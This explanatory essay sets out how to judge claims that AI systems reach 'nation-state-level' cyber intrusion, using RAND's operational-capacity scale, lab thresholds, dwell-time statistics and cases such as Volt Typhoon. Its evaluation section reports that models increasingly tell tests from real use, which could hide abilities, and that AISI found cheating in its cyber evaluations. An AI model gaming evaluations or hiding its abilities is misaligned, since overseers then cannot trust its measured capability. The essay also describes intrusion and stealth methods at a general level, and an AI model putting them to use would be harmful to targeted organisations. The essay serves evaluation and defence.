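# Nation-state-level cyber intrusion: what would count, and how to judge claims that AI systems have reached it

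## Network intrusions, state-backed hackers and AI cyber tests

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the intruder does there. Criminals break into networks for money, usually by stealing data or locking up systems and demanding a ransom. States do it through intelligence services, military units or hacking groups that work for them, mostly to steal secrets or gain a foothold they could use to do damage later. People judge hacking skill against the better state-backed groups, which is why they often use the phrase "nation-state-level" when an AI system does something impressive in a security test.

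Two announcements in early December 2026 could prompt claims that AI systems have reached nation-state-level cyber intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new AI models for the British government, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken through a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. In the same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to many incidents in which attackers used AI-driven hacking tools against government bodies and critical infrastructure.

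Neither announcement establishes that an AI system can do what a state service does. No person or AI was watching the simulated network for intruders. As Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned, the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The tools in CISA's incidents let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but the agency saw no new methods.

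### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a state service wants the unpublished designs of a company that builds ship engines. The first stage, choosing a target, takes little work because only this company has the designs. The service still has to learn which people, suppliers and internet-facing systems the company depends on.

The attackers then enter the network, which they may do through an employee's password, a flaw in a machine that faces the internet, or a supplier whose connection the company trusts. Defenders can sometimes stop an intrusion at this stage. In July 2025 Salt Typhoon, a China-based espionage group, got into a European telecommunications organisation through a flaw in a remote-access appliance, but defenders spotted the group before it could go any deeper, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

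The first account or machine an intruder controls usually has few privileges and no access to the design archive. The intruder therefore tries to gain administrator privileges and move between machines until one of them holds something valuable. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, count this movement among the steps that attackers could not reliably automate before advanced AI, since every network is different and someone has to work out each one individually. AISI's December test stopped at about this point. The models had to recover an administrator's credential, and the score did not cover anything a real intruder would do with it afterwards.

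An intelligence service that wants the engine designs will probably want next year's designs too, so it has to keep its access through restarts, password changes and software updates without being noticed. Investigators call the time between first entry and discovery the dwell time. In the last stage, the intruder takes data or causes damage, which was the purpose of the intrusion. Salt Typhoon's campaign against American telecommunications companies illustrates what a state may want. The White House confirmed in December 2024 that the group had compromised at least eight providers. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the calls and texts of particular people in government and politics, and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

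Real intrusions do not follow these stages in order. Intruders return to earlier stages, and some skip most of the list. In one case that Microsoft described in November 2026, an AI agent went from searching public code for leaked credentials to taking data out of a company's cloud storage in five minutes, and hardly anything it did could be called staying.

The common catalogue for this behaviour is MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains and publishes. It sorts what investigators have seen in real intrusions into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment) and techniques (how). This lets investigators and evaluators use the same name for the same act, and companies that sell AI security tests measure performance against the catalogue. But ATT&CK is a poor measure of skill, because a clumsy password theft and an expert one may fall under the same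 entry. CISA's judgement that the new AI tools leave attackers' tactics and techniques unchanged therefore doesn't show whether those tools are crude or excellent. A claim that a model "covers" most of ATT&CK describes the range of things it can do, but not how skilfully it does them.

### What sets an advanced persistent threat apart

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, long-standing hacking group, usually state-backed, that pursues chosen targets over months or years. An opportunistic attacker, typically a criminal, attacks whichever target proves weak. The two differ in five ways.

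Choice of target matters most, because much of the rest follows from it. Murphy and Stone describe the criminal's decision as an economic one, in which an attack is worth launching if the next dollar spent on it brings back more than a dollar. Vulnerable companies far outnumber trained attackers, so a criminal who meets resistance can go elsewhere. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. The service that wants the engine designs has to get past whatever defences this one company has. An AI system that could get into one network in twenty would make a criminal rich but would be close to useless to that service.

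State-backed hackers can also be more patient than criminals, who lose income with each extra week they spend on a difficult target. An espionage service can keep people on the same target for a year, waiting for an employee to make a mistake or for a new flaw to turn up.

Intruders need to stay hidden for different lengths of time. A ransom gang must stay hidden only until it delivers its demand, whereas a spy's access loses much of its value once the victim discovers it. States often also want to hide their own involvement, which is a separate task from hiding the intrusion. Murphy and Stone note that intelligence agencies have identified many perpetrators through human traces, such as habits in the design of an attack, reused malicious software, or the place the attack came from. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an intrusion and with what confidence, relies on such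 traces. Operational security is the set of practices an operator uses to avoid leaving them.

An opportunist can do well with public or purchased tools because the targets are weak. The better state groups can also write custom tools, meaning software that the attacker has made or substantially adapted, and can obtain zero-days. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or a working attack that uses one. Prompt updating gives no protection against a zero-day because no update exists to fix the flaw. Such attacks take a lot of skilled labour to develop. One 2017 estimate that Murphy and Stone cite puts the average time for turning a flaw into a working attack at about three weeks, and some operations, such as the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, needed several different attacks together. But an APT does not use a zero-day where a stolen password will do, so the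 absence of a zero-day from an intrusion is weak evidence about the attackers' skill.

The last difference is how attackers respond to being discovered. An opportunist tends to leave, or to rush the theft or ransom demand. An APT is more likely to persist. It may go quiet, use a second way in that the defenders missed, replace the tools that investigators identified, and try again months later. This is probably the hardest of the five differences to observe from outside, because victims have little reason to publish what happened when they tried to remove an intruder.

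These are two ends of a range, and state-backed groups operate at different points along it. In November 2026 Microsoft reported that Salt Typhoon and several other Chinese and North Korean groups had taken up ARTEX, a free AI-driven hacking tool that does not hide its activity by default. One of them, Storm-0940, logged more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in a single run of password guessing, which is conspicuous. Another Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine of them, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. These operations were state-backed, but the way they were carried out looks a good deal like opportunism. A state-backed group's use of an AI tool therefore doesn't prove that the tool performs at the level of such a group's best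 work. That level has to be judged from what the intruder did, and the research organisation RAND has built a five-step scale of attackers that helps with this.

AI may also make criminal intrusions harder to tell apart from state ones. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they focused on high-value targets while everyone else faced automated scanning. Agents, he argues, are cheap enough to search anyone's old websites and forgotten systems. If he is right, close study of the target will stop being a sign that a state is involved.

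### Four kinds of evidence about AI systems

The oldest kind of test is the isolated hacking puzzle, known as capture-the-flag because the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. These puzzles can show that a model has a particular skill when someone has already set out the problem, but not whether it can combine such skills. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that AI teams at an April 2025 contest solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, keeping pace with 403 human teams on them, but fell well behind on the final challenges, which took several steps. Models have improved greatly since then, but evaluators moved on to longer tasks because models did worse on multi-step challenges.

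Exploit-writing benchmarks test whether a model can produce a working attack (an exploit) against flawed software. They can show whether a model can make one of the intruder's tools. But models quickly reach the maximum score, after which the benchmark can't measure further improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of these benchmarks, ExploitBench. Harder versions require models to find previously unknown flaws in real products.

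A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a person or an AI can attack safely while evaluators measure how far the attack gets. Ranges can show whether a model can link the stages of an intrusion without help. AISI has described its own ranges as expert-built networks with a chain of weaknesses that begins at the point of initial network access, so they don't test how a model chooses a target or, often, how it gets in. At the time of that description, the ranges also had no active defender, meaning a person, team or AI that watches the network and responds to the intruder, and they did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

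Reports of real attacks are the only evidence that involves real victims and defences, and they can show what attackers have achieved with AI. However, investigators work from traces, which may not reveal how much of the work a person did, and details are often missing. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The public also hears only about intrusions that somebody caught, and noisy tools get caught. A quiet AI-run intrusion, the kind most worth knowing about, is therefore the least likely to appear in any report.

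Different kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. The security company Irregular ran all three kinds on GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, had an average success rate of 59% on scenarios that cover a whole attack, and had no success on the hardest tier of tasks that require zero-days in real software and hardware. These figures can't be compared exactly because they measure different things, and "at least once" is a generous standard. Quoting only one of them could make the model seem either very capable or barely capable.

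Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, instructions, budget and disabled safeguards. When AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a range, its performance was still improving at that limit. Failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. Scores can also overstate ability. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass should count only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. Success with safeguards disabled shows what the model can do, which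 may be well beyond what the public can get from the released product.

### Who is doing the work

"AI can carry out nation-state-level intrusions" may mean that an AI can do so alone, with a skilled operator, or with an unskilled one. People mix up these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Saying that an AI acts alone means that a person sets a goal and the AI does the rest, including recovering from its own mistakes. Cyber ranges directly test whether an AI can do this.

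In the best-known case of a skilled operator using AI, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The AI carried out some 80 to 90% of the operational tasks, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Reports First Known AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. This is a share of tasks, which vary in difficulty. People chose the targets, which is what separates an APT from an opportunist. They also gave the strategic approvals and checked the AI's output, which was sometimes wrong. The campaign relied mainly on common open-source tools. The figure is therefore strong evidence that AI saved labour, but much weaker evidence that it could have run the campaign by itself.

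The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. iAfrica reports that South Korean police have arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and that most of the attacks involved ARTEX. Harm on that scale is serious, but an opportunistic campaign with many victims does not show that the attackers could breach a well-defended target chosen in advance.

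For both kinds of operator, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a human attacker does with an AI system than without it. Estimating it requires comparing people who have the system with similar people who don't. Testing a model on its own doesn't measure uplift and can give a misleading impression of it. A model that gets stuck halfway through a cyber range may still greatly help an expert who can see why it is stuck and push it along, while one that finishes may add little except speed to a team that could have finished anyway. AISI acknowledged that a human steering the agent could have improved on its December results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out.

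## Deciding what "nation-state-level" means

People who call an intrusion "nation-state-level" may mean that a government ordered it, that the attackers had a government's resources, or that they worked as well as a government's best hackers. All three are often true of a human espionage group, since the service that orders the operation also pays for it and trains the staff. With an AI system, one can be true without the others, and someone who has evidence for one may leave the audience to assume the other two.

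State backing and technical skill don't always go together among human attackers either. Ben Buchanan, who studies cyber conflict, collects several cases in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*. In 2013 the security company Mandiant tied a group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese military. Buchanan finds the evidence solid but notes that many of the group's methods weren't especially new. So this was a state operation of fairly ordinary quality, much like the ARTEX campaigns of 2026. The intruders who attacked the Sands casino company in 2014 wiped many of its computers, but they understood the network so poorly that their destructive code did not spread as far as it could have.

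It is also risky to infer sponsorship from execution. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, warned that the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to determine its origin. A person judging an AI system can mostly set sponsorship aside. If a teenager's agent keeps control of a well-defended network for a year, the result is alarming even though no state is involved. Resources are a useful but indirect measure of ability, so a claim about ability has to be about execution.

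### Why the word "sophisticated" is weak evidence

In 2015 the British telecommunications company TalkTalk suffered several breaches. It called one "sophisticated and coordinated" and another "significant and sustained". The police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. At least one breach relied on SQL injection, an old technique that basic precautions block. It makes a website pass an attacker's commands to its database. The regulator gave TalkTalk the largest fine it had ever issued.

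In the same year, the security company Kaspersky used similar language about Equation, a group that is quite likely part of the US National Security Agency. Equation had many custom tools and could hide code in the firmware of hard drives (the built-in software that makes a drive work), where it would survive even if the victim erased the whole drive. We learn very little about Equation or the TalkTalk teenagers from an adjective that fits both.

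Buchanan explains this by pointing out that victims usually choose the adjective and have reasons to exaggerate. Disclosure rules force companies to admit breaches, and customers are more forgiving if no reasonable defence would have worked. A company that blames a brilliant attacker may also have a stronger insurance claim than one that admits to bad security. One analyst he quotes says that blaming nation-state hackers "means money all around". Security companies gain publicity from describing a frightening enemy, and journalists rarely have the forensic data to check such claims. As The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations* points out, people also tend to infer skill from success, although skilled operations can fail and crude ones often succeed against weak defences.

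Buchanan was writing before AI agents could carry out intrusions, but the same incentives plausibly apply to claims about AI attacks. A victim might find it less embarrassing to have been breached by an unprecedented AI attacker than through an old password. A developer may want customers to think its model is powerful, and a company that sells defences against AI attacks has an obvious interest in such attacks happening. These incentives don't make their claims false, but they do mean that the description of an attack should count for much less than the record of what the attacker did.

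However, skilled attackers often choose simple methods. Buchanan calls this the conservation of sophistication. An attacker has reason to use the least sophisticated capability that will work. Public tools are cheap, staff already know how to use them, and they give investigators fewer clues about who is responsible. Rare tools also lose value when someone discovers them. Researchers believe that Equation used its hard-drive technique only about five times.

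A model that reproduces an ordinary state intrusion has matched what the state chose to do in that case, which may be far below what the state could do. A model that succeeds with public tools may also have more ability than it needed to use. An evaluator can't tell from an easy target whether an attacker, human or AI, could do more, so judging its full ability requires a target where simple methods fail.

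Buchanan adapts a list from David Aitel, a former National Security Agency operator. Aitel compared operations by how attackers obtain tools, use them, communicate over the network, test their work, persist on a machine and maintain operational security. At the low end of operational security, an attacker uses one set of tools everywhere, so an investigator who finds one operation can find the others. At the high end, each operation has its own tools and infrastructure. The operators of a toolkit called Project Sauron worked this way and avoided public detection for at least five years.

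Buchanan adds three signs that concern the operation as a whole: speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. Speed is now a less reliable sign of skill. For a human team, getting from first entry to the objective quickly suggests practice and preparation, but an AI agent types and reads faster than any person, so it can be fast but clumsy. Mistakes and ambition seem to work much better as signs when the attacker is an AI.

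### RAND's five operational capacities

The best available scale for attackers' resources comes from work on protecting AI companies. RAND (2024) defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, to describe how strong an attacker a company would have to keep out to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions and extends the work to research secrets.

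| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; a separate case is an insider with fewer resources but real access |
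| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, plus state resources |

The levels describe operations rather than groups. A capable gang that attacks targets at random is running an OC2 operation, and the same must be true of a state service that assigns one person to a minor target for a few weeks. Each level has a title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, but RAND treats these as examples, and the definitions override them. Each level also includes the capacities of those below it, and the figures describe its upper end. OC4 therefore covers everything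 from slightly more than ten people could do to what a hundred could do, so anyone who claims that a model has reached OC4 should say which end of that range they mean.

OC4 is the most natural meaning of "nation-state-level". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies there, and the top cyber nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers only the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states, so using it as the threshold would exclude nearly everything that states do.

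Applying the scale to AI requires some care, because it defines ability by what people would need to match it. Suppose a model does in a weekend, for $5,000 of computing, what ten professionals would do in four months. That operation has an OC2 budget but an OC3 result. Defenders have to worry about the result, so the clearest wording is "OC3-equivalent", with the actual cost given separately. The low cost also matters, but as a measure of how many attackers could afford the operation rather than how good it is.

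Prices can also overstate what an attack costs a state. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a working attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the people and tools can reuse them, so one more operation costs it much less than that. A model that finds such an exploit has therefore not necessarily saved a state service $500,000.

Counting victims is another mistake. RAND's experts estimated whether a single operation would succeed, and RAND cautions that making many attempts at a given level raises the chance that one will work. The relevant measure is how often a model succeeds against the same chosen target.

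The evidence for the top of the scale is also weaker than the evidence for the bottom. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of. People outside government who compare a model with top state operations therefore haven't seen most of those operations.

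### An older scale based on flaws

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, drew up six tiers of attacker in its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. Attackers in the bottom two tiers use known flaws, those in the middle two discover new ones, and those in the top two create flaws, for example by tampering with a product during design, manufacture or shipping. States in the sixth tier can also combine hacking with the rest of their military and intelligence power.

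The board's scale has an advantage for judging AI because it depends on whether a model found a new flaw, which cheap labour doesn't distort. But it barely accounts for what attackers do after they get in. A model that finds zero-days would rank in the middle tiers even if it set off every alarm, while an espionage team that used stolen passwords to stay in a network for three years would rank as a beginner.

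Creating flaws is also a less reliable sign of state power than it used to be. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that attackers at every level could plausibly tamper with the open-source components that most AI software relies on. Tampering with hardware remained much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. Anyone who claims that a model reaches the board's top tiers should therefore specify what kind of product it tampered with.

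### What no software brings with it

Much of what an OC4 or OC5 operation can do happens away from a keyboard. The 44 routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for stealing research secrets include bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired by the target. They also include breaking into buildings, removing storage devices, planting portable devices and tapping communications. State operators have legal cover too, meaning their own government will not arrest them and may compel a telephone company to help.

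Someone could reasonably object that this makes the top of the scale unfair to AI. No model has a building pass, but neither does a brilliant human hacker working alone. If we would still call that hacker as good as the people in a state team, we should say the same of a model that does the technical work equally well.

The objection is right about claims that compare a model with people doing the same job, such as "This model is as good as the network operators in an OC4 team." A test of that claim should give the humans and the model the same starting access and the same intelligence. If the human team gets a password from a bribed employee, the model should get it too, and should not be marked down because it did not do the bribing.

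It fails against the different claim that the model gives its user what a state has. Some networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and getting into one may require someone to carry something into the building. Someone with an excellent model but nobody to do this may be unable to get in. A state with the same model also has people who can do it. So the same system could leave a criminal group well short of OC4 while making an existing OC4 service considerably stronger.

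The boundary is somewhat blurry. A model can write to an employee, pretend to be a recruiter and perhaps pay someone to act for it, so software can do some "human intelligence" work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated routes through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, which suggests that many of these routes don't need a spy agency. Legal cover is different, because a model can't become a government by persuading people. The simplest fix is for whoever makes the claim to list which of these resources the comparison leaves out and which ones people supplied.

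### Laboratory thresholds measure something else

AI companies use cyber thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds were never meant to compare models with state hackers, though people quote them that way.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, OpenAI's highest level, and a model reaches the level if it meets either one. The first is that the model can find flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world ...", and do so "without human intervention". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has supplied "only a high level desired goal".

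The exploit condition is about making cyberweapons. "Hardened" and "real-world" rule out toy problems, and "many" rules out a single lucky find, though OpenAI gives no number. A model could meet the condition in a laboratory without entering a company's network. That would demonstrate an ability the better state groups prize, but it wouldn't show what the model would do once inside a network.

The strategy condition comes closer to describing a whole intrusion, but "end-to-end" doesn't specify where the intrusion ends. An attack that takes a file and leaves ten minutes later could count. A hardened target may also be difficult to break into but unmonitored, as a simulated network can be. Requiring a "novel" strategy is odd because most state operations aren't novel. A model that carried out a flawless textbook espionage campaign might not meet the condition, although it would deserve the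 label "nation-state-level" more than many systems that did.

Neither condition for "Critical" mentions staying inside a network, staying hidden or surviving discovery. Yet Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes OpenAI's High threshold, the level below, as covering working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Leaving stealth out of the higher level need not be a mistake, because a model that can break into many critical systems calls for strong safeguards whether or not it can hide afterwards. But it does mean that a model could reach "Critical" without being as good as a state service.

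How a company came to its rating also matters. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By September, OpenAI believed that the model met the threshold, mostly on evidence about finding and exploiting flaws. Its plain-language summary of the level that month restated only the exploit condition, and softened it to work done without a person guiding each step. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have assumed that Astra had met the strategy condition too.

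The other two leading laboratories can't supply a matching figure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, points out that the company's risk report the following month also had no cyber chapter or rating, even though cyber was the largest driver of change in the document. The policy does cite RAND's work, but as a standard for how well developers should protect dangerous models from theft, not as a measure of how well a model can steal.

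Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. How much harm it adds depends on who the attackers are and how many there are, as well as on the model. A system that greatly helped only highly skilled attackers might therefore add much less harm than one that made thousands of mediocre criminals slightly more capable, and the second system might cross the threshold while being far below OC4.

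Because companies define cyber thresholds differently, three laboratories could test identical models and one could report that its model had crossed the threshold, another that it had not, and the third that it had no threshold. Claims that a model has "passed the company's cyber threshold" therefore can't be compared between companies without checking how each threshold is worded.

A 2026 definition comes closer to describing a whole operation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, uses "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, for AI systems that run whole hacking campaigns by themselves at the level of top criminal groups and state hackers. Just Security puts the minimum at an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Its example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management,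 in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks taking the security-clearance files of millions of people.

This definition usefully requires independence from start to finish, and its months-long time scale makes it hard to satisfy with a brief intrusion. But its minimum is around the top of OC3, which RAND describes as ten people with up to a million dollars, and "tens" of people would already fall in OC4. The wording "criminal groups and nation-state hackers" therefore covers a wide range of capability. A system could qualify as a HACCA by matching a good ransomware gang, and a headline could then truthfully use the words "nation-state" for its category.

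### A five-line capability profile

No single label is enough, so it helps to record a claim on five separate lines. This capability profile was created for this reference and has no official standing. It includes persistence and operational security from the list that Buchanan adapted, along with the features that distinguish an APT from an opportunist. It leaves out speed and overall success for the reasons above.

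Each line gets one of four grades:

- **Shown:** the system did it under conditions that made it hard, no person did the difficult part, and someone checked how it was done.
- **Partly shown:** the system did some of it, or did it under easier conditions, or needed a person for a difficult step.
- **Not tested:** nothing in the test or incident gave the system a proper occasion to do it.
- **Failed:** the system had a proper occasion, with serious elicitation, and could not do it.

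The two human cases from 2015 show how the grades work. For people, "the system" is simply the attacking team.

| Line | What the attacker must do | TalkTalk intruders | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen defended target | Get into a target picked in advance, past defences that would turn an opportunist away | Not tested | Shown |
| Sustained access | Keep access for as long as the mission needs, through ordinary changes to the network | Not tested | Shown |
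| Concealment | Keep defenders from noticing, and keep investigators from working out who did it | Failed | Partly shown |
| Custom tools | Make or substantially adapt tools, including zero-days where nothing simpler works | Not tested | Shown |
| Response to discovery | Keep or regain access after defenders have found the intrusion | Not tested | Partly shown |

The TalkTalk intruders get "not tested" on the first line because the company had not taken basic precautions. They wanted data they could sell rather than long-term access, and an old technique was enough. They fail on concealment because they left enough information for the police to find them fairly quickly.

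Equation's record is also imperfect. Once investigators had found its tools in one place, they could spot them in important targets all over the world, which is a failure of operational security. Its hard-drive code would survive a determined clean-up, but dealing with a defender who knows you are there takes more than that. Since even a group this capable has two incomplete lines, a press release implying that an AI model has completed all five deserves some suspicion.

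Adding up the grades would hide the information that the profile is meant to preserve. For example, a system with four strong grades and a failure on concealment might be excellent for sabotage but useless for espionage. "Not tested" must also stay separate from "failed". Readers who count untested lines as failures will underrate new models, but the more common mistake at present is probably to ignore those lines and overrate the models.

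The grades should be accompanied by a note on the level of the target and its defenders, because "shown" against a small firm is a different achievement from "shown" against a ministry. A second note should record whether the AI worked alone, with a skilled operator or with an unskilled one. On this profile, OpenAI's exploit condition would fill in the custom tools line and leave the other four at "not tested".

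### Placing a claim on the scale

Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model "equals a state team", by which it means that the model works alone at the keyboard. The target is the ship-engine company from earlier.

At OC3, the claim is that the model can do what ten experienced professionals could do in several months with up to a million dollars. To support it, the laboratory would need to show the model breaking into a realistic copy of such a company, with competent security staff on duty, and staying long enough to find and remove the designs. The first two lines of the profile should read "shown". Concealment and custom tools should be at least "partly shown", since ten professionals would adapt their tools and try to avoid being caught early. Response to discovery could remain untested, because a criminal syndicate may well give up once discovered. Ideally, a human team of about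 that size would attack the same network for comparison. This would be an impressive result, but calling the model a "state team" would still overstate it.

The phrase "nation-state-level" does fit OC4, but a claim at that level needs much more evidence. The model is now being compared with 100 people working for a year. The defenders should be actively hunting for intruders, and the model should keep its access for months rather than days. The defenders should also find part of the intrusion and try to remove it, because an intelligence service that wants next year's designs has to cope with that. All five lines should read "shown". Leading states run such operations more than 100 times a year, so one success would not be enough. The laboratory should report how often the model succeeds across several different targets, including the attempts that failed.

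If the human team's spies could bribe an engineer or intercept the company's calls, the laboratory would have to either give the model the same help or narrow its claim to "equals the network operators of a state team". The narrower claim would still matter a great deal to the engine company.

It is hard to say what public evidence could show that a model has reached OC5. The comparison is with 1,000 people, some of them years ahead of published work, working for years on one of a government's highest priorities. If a model invented a method of attack that outside experts agreed was new, that would be strong evidence on the custom tools line. But outsiders, including AI laboratories, have no good record of what OC5 teams do on the other lines, and no ordinary test runs for years. People with access to classified operations might be able to make the comparison, but everyone else would probably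 have to take their word for it.

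## Testing for sustained access

States maintain access to a network either to keep collecting intelligence, such as the ship-engine company's future designs, or to have it ready for later use. A government may want to be able to shut down a water plant during a war, and it can't count on breaking in during the week the war starts.

Both purposes require more than a quick theft does. The intruder needs several ways back in, because a single stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. It has to do very little, since every action gives defenders something to notice, but it must still adapt to routine changes in the network, as staff leave, passwords expire and companies replace old machines. It also has to keep to its original goal through months in which most days call for no action. An intelligence service manages this with files and shifts of staff. An AI agent can work with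 only a limited amount of text at a time and has to rely on its own notes for anything older, so evaluators shouldn't assume that it can do the same.

### Volt Typhoon and the Canadian networks

The best public example of intruders keeping access for later use is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that American agencies and their partners first described in May 2023. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, confirmed that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It also reported indications that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

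The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems, partly because spies would have taken more data. The intruders stole credentials and explored the networks but, according to security companies, took no other data. In one case they had reached an industrial control system and could have moved to a second.

The group maintained its access by repeatedly stealing account credentials. At one victim, it probably copied the central database of accounts and their scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. At another, it did so twice in nine months. Many of the passwords from the first theft would have expired by the last one, so the group appears to have repeated the thefts to replace them.

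This was hard to notice because the group mostly used real accounts and the administrative tools already on the network, a practice known as living off the land. Security software that searches for hostile programs had very little to find. The record looks much the same whether an intruder or the real administrator uses the account to run a tool, so a defender has to realise that the administrator had no reason to run it. The group also studied normal activity on the network, and CISA and its partners think that in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

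Some of the victims were small organisations with limited defences, so those five years are not equivalent to five years against a good security team. The operators were not flawless either. Security companies saw them adjust and repeat commands as if they were experimenting. An AI system could match much of what Volt Typhoon did without being perfect.

Canada's experience is closer to ordinary espionage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, which covers information up to September 2024, reports that Chinese actors had compromised at least 20 federal government networks over the previous four years. It also reports that Chinese actors had kept access to multiple government networks over the previous five years and collected communications from them. The figure of 20 counts compromised networks and doesn't measure how long any intrusion lasted,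 so the Centre's findings do not amount to a claim that the actors kept access to 20 networks for four years.

### Why dwell time also measures the defender

The most widely quoted statistics on dwell time come from Mandiant, which investigates breaches for its clients. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had joined companies as staff or contractors. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back in, averaged 393 days. That figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians.

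A dwell time of 122 days is an unreliable mark for AI systems to reach. Dwell time ends when somebody discovers the intruder, so it depends on how well defenders search as well as how well intruders hide. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median was 146 days in 2015. It has since fallen about tenfold, and attackers have surely not become that much worse at hiding. Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall. Ransomware may explain another part, because ransom gangs choose when to reveal themselves by sending a demand. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first heard of the breach from the attackers 44% of the time.

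How long an intruder lasts also depends partly on the defender. *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider reported it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that deliberately settle on routers and remote-access devices, where standard monitoring software usually doesn't run. An intruder on such a device may last a year mainly because nobody is monitoring it.

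The published figures are probably too low for the most patient intruders, for two reasons. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so when investigators find someone who has been inside for a year, the record of the break-in is gone. The statistics also leave out intruders who were never found.

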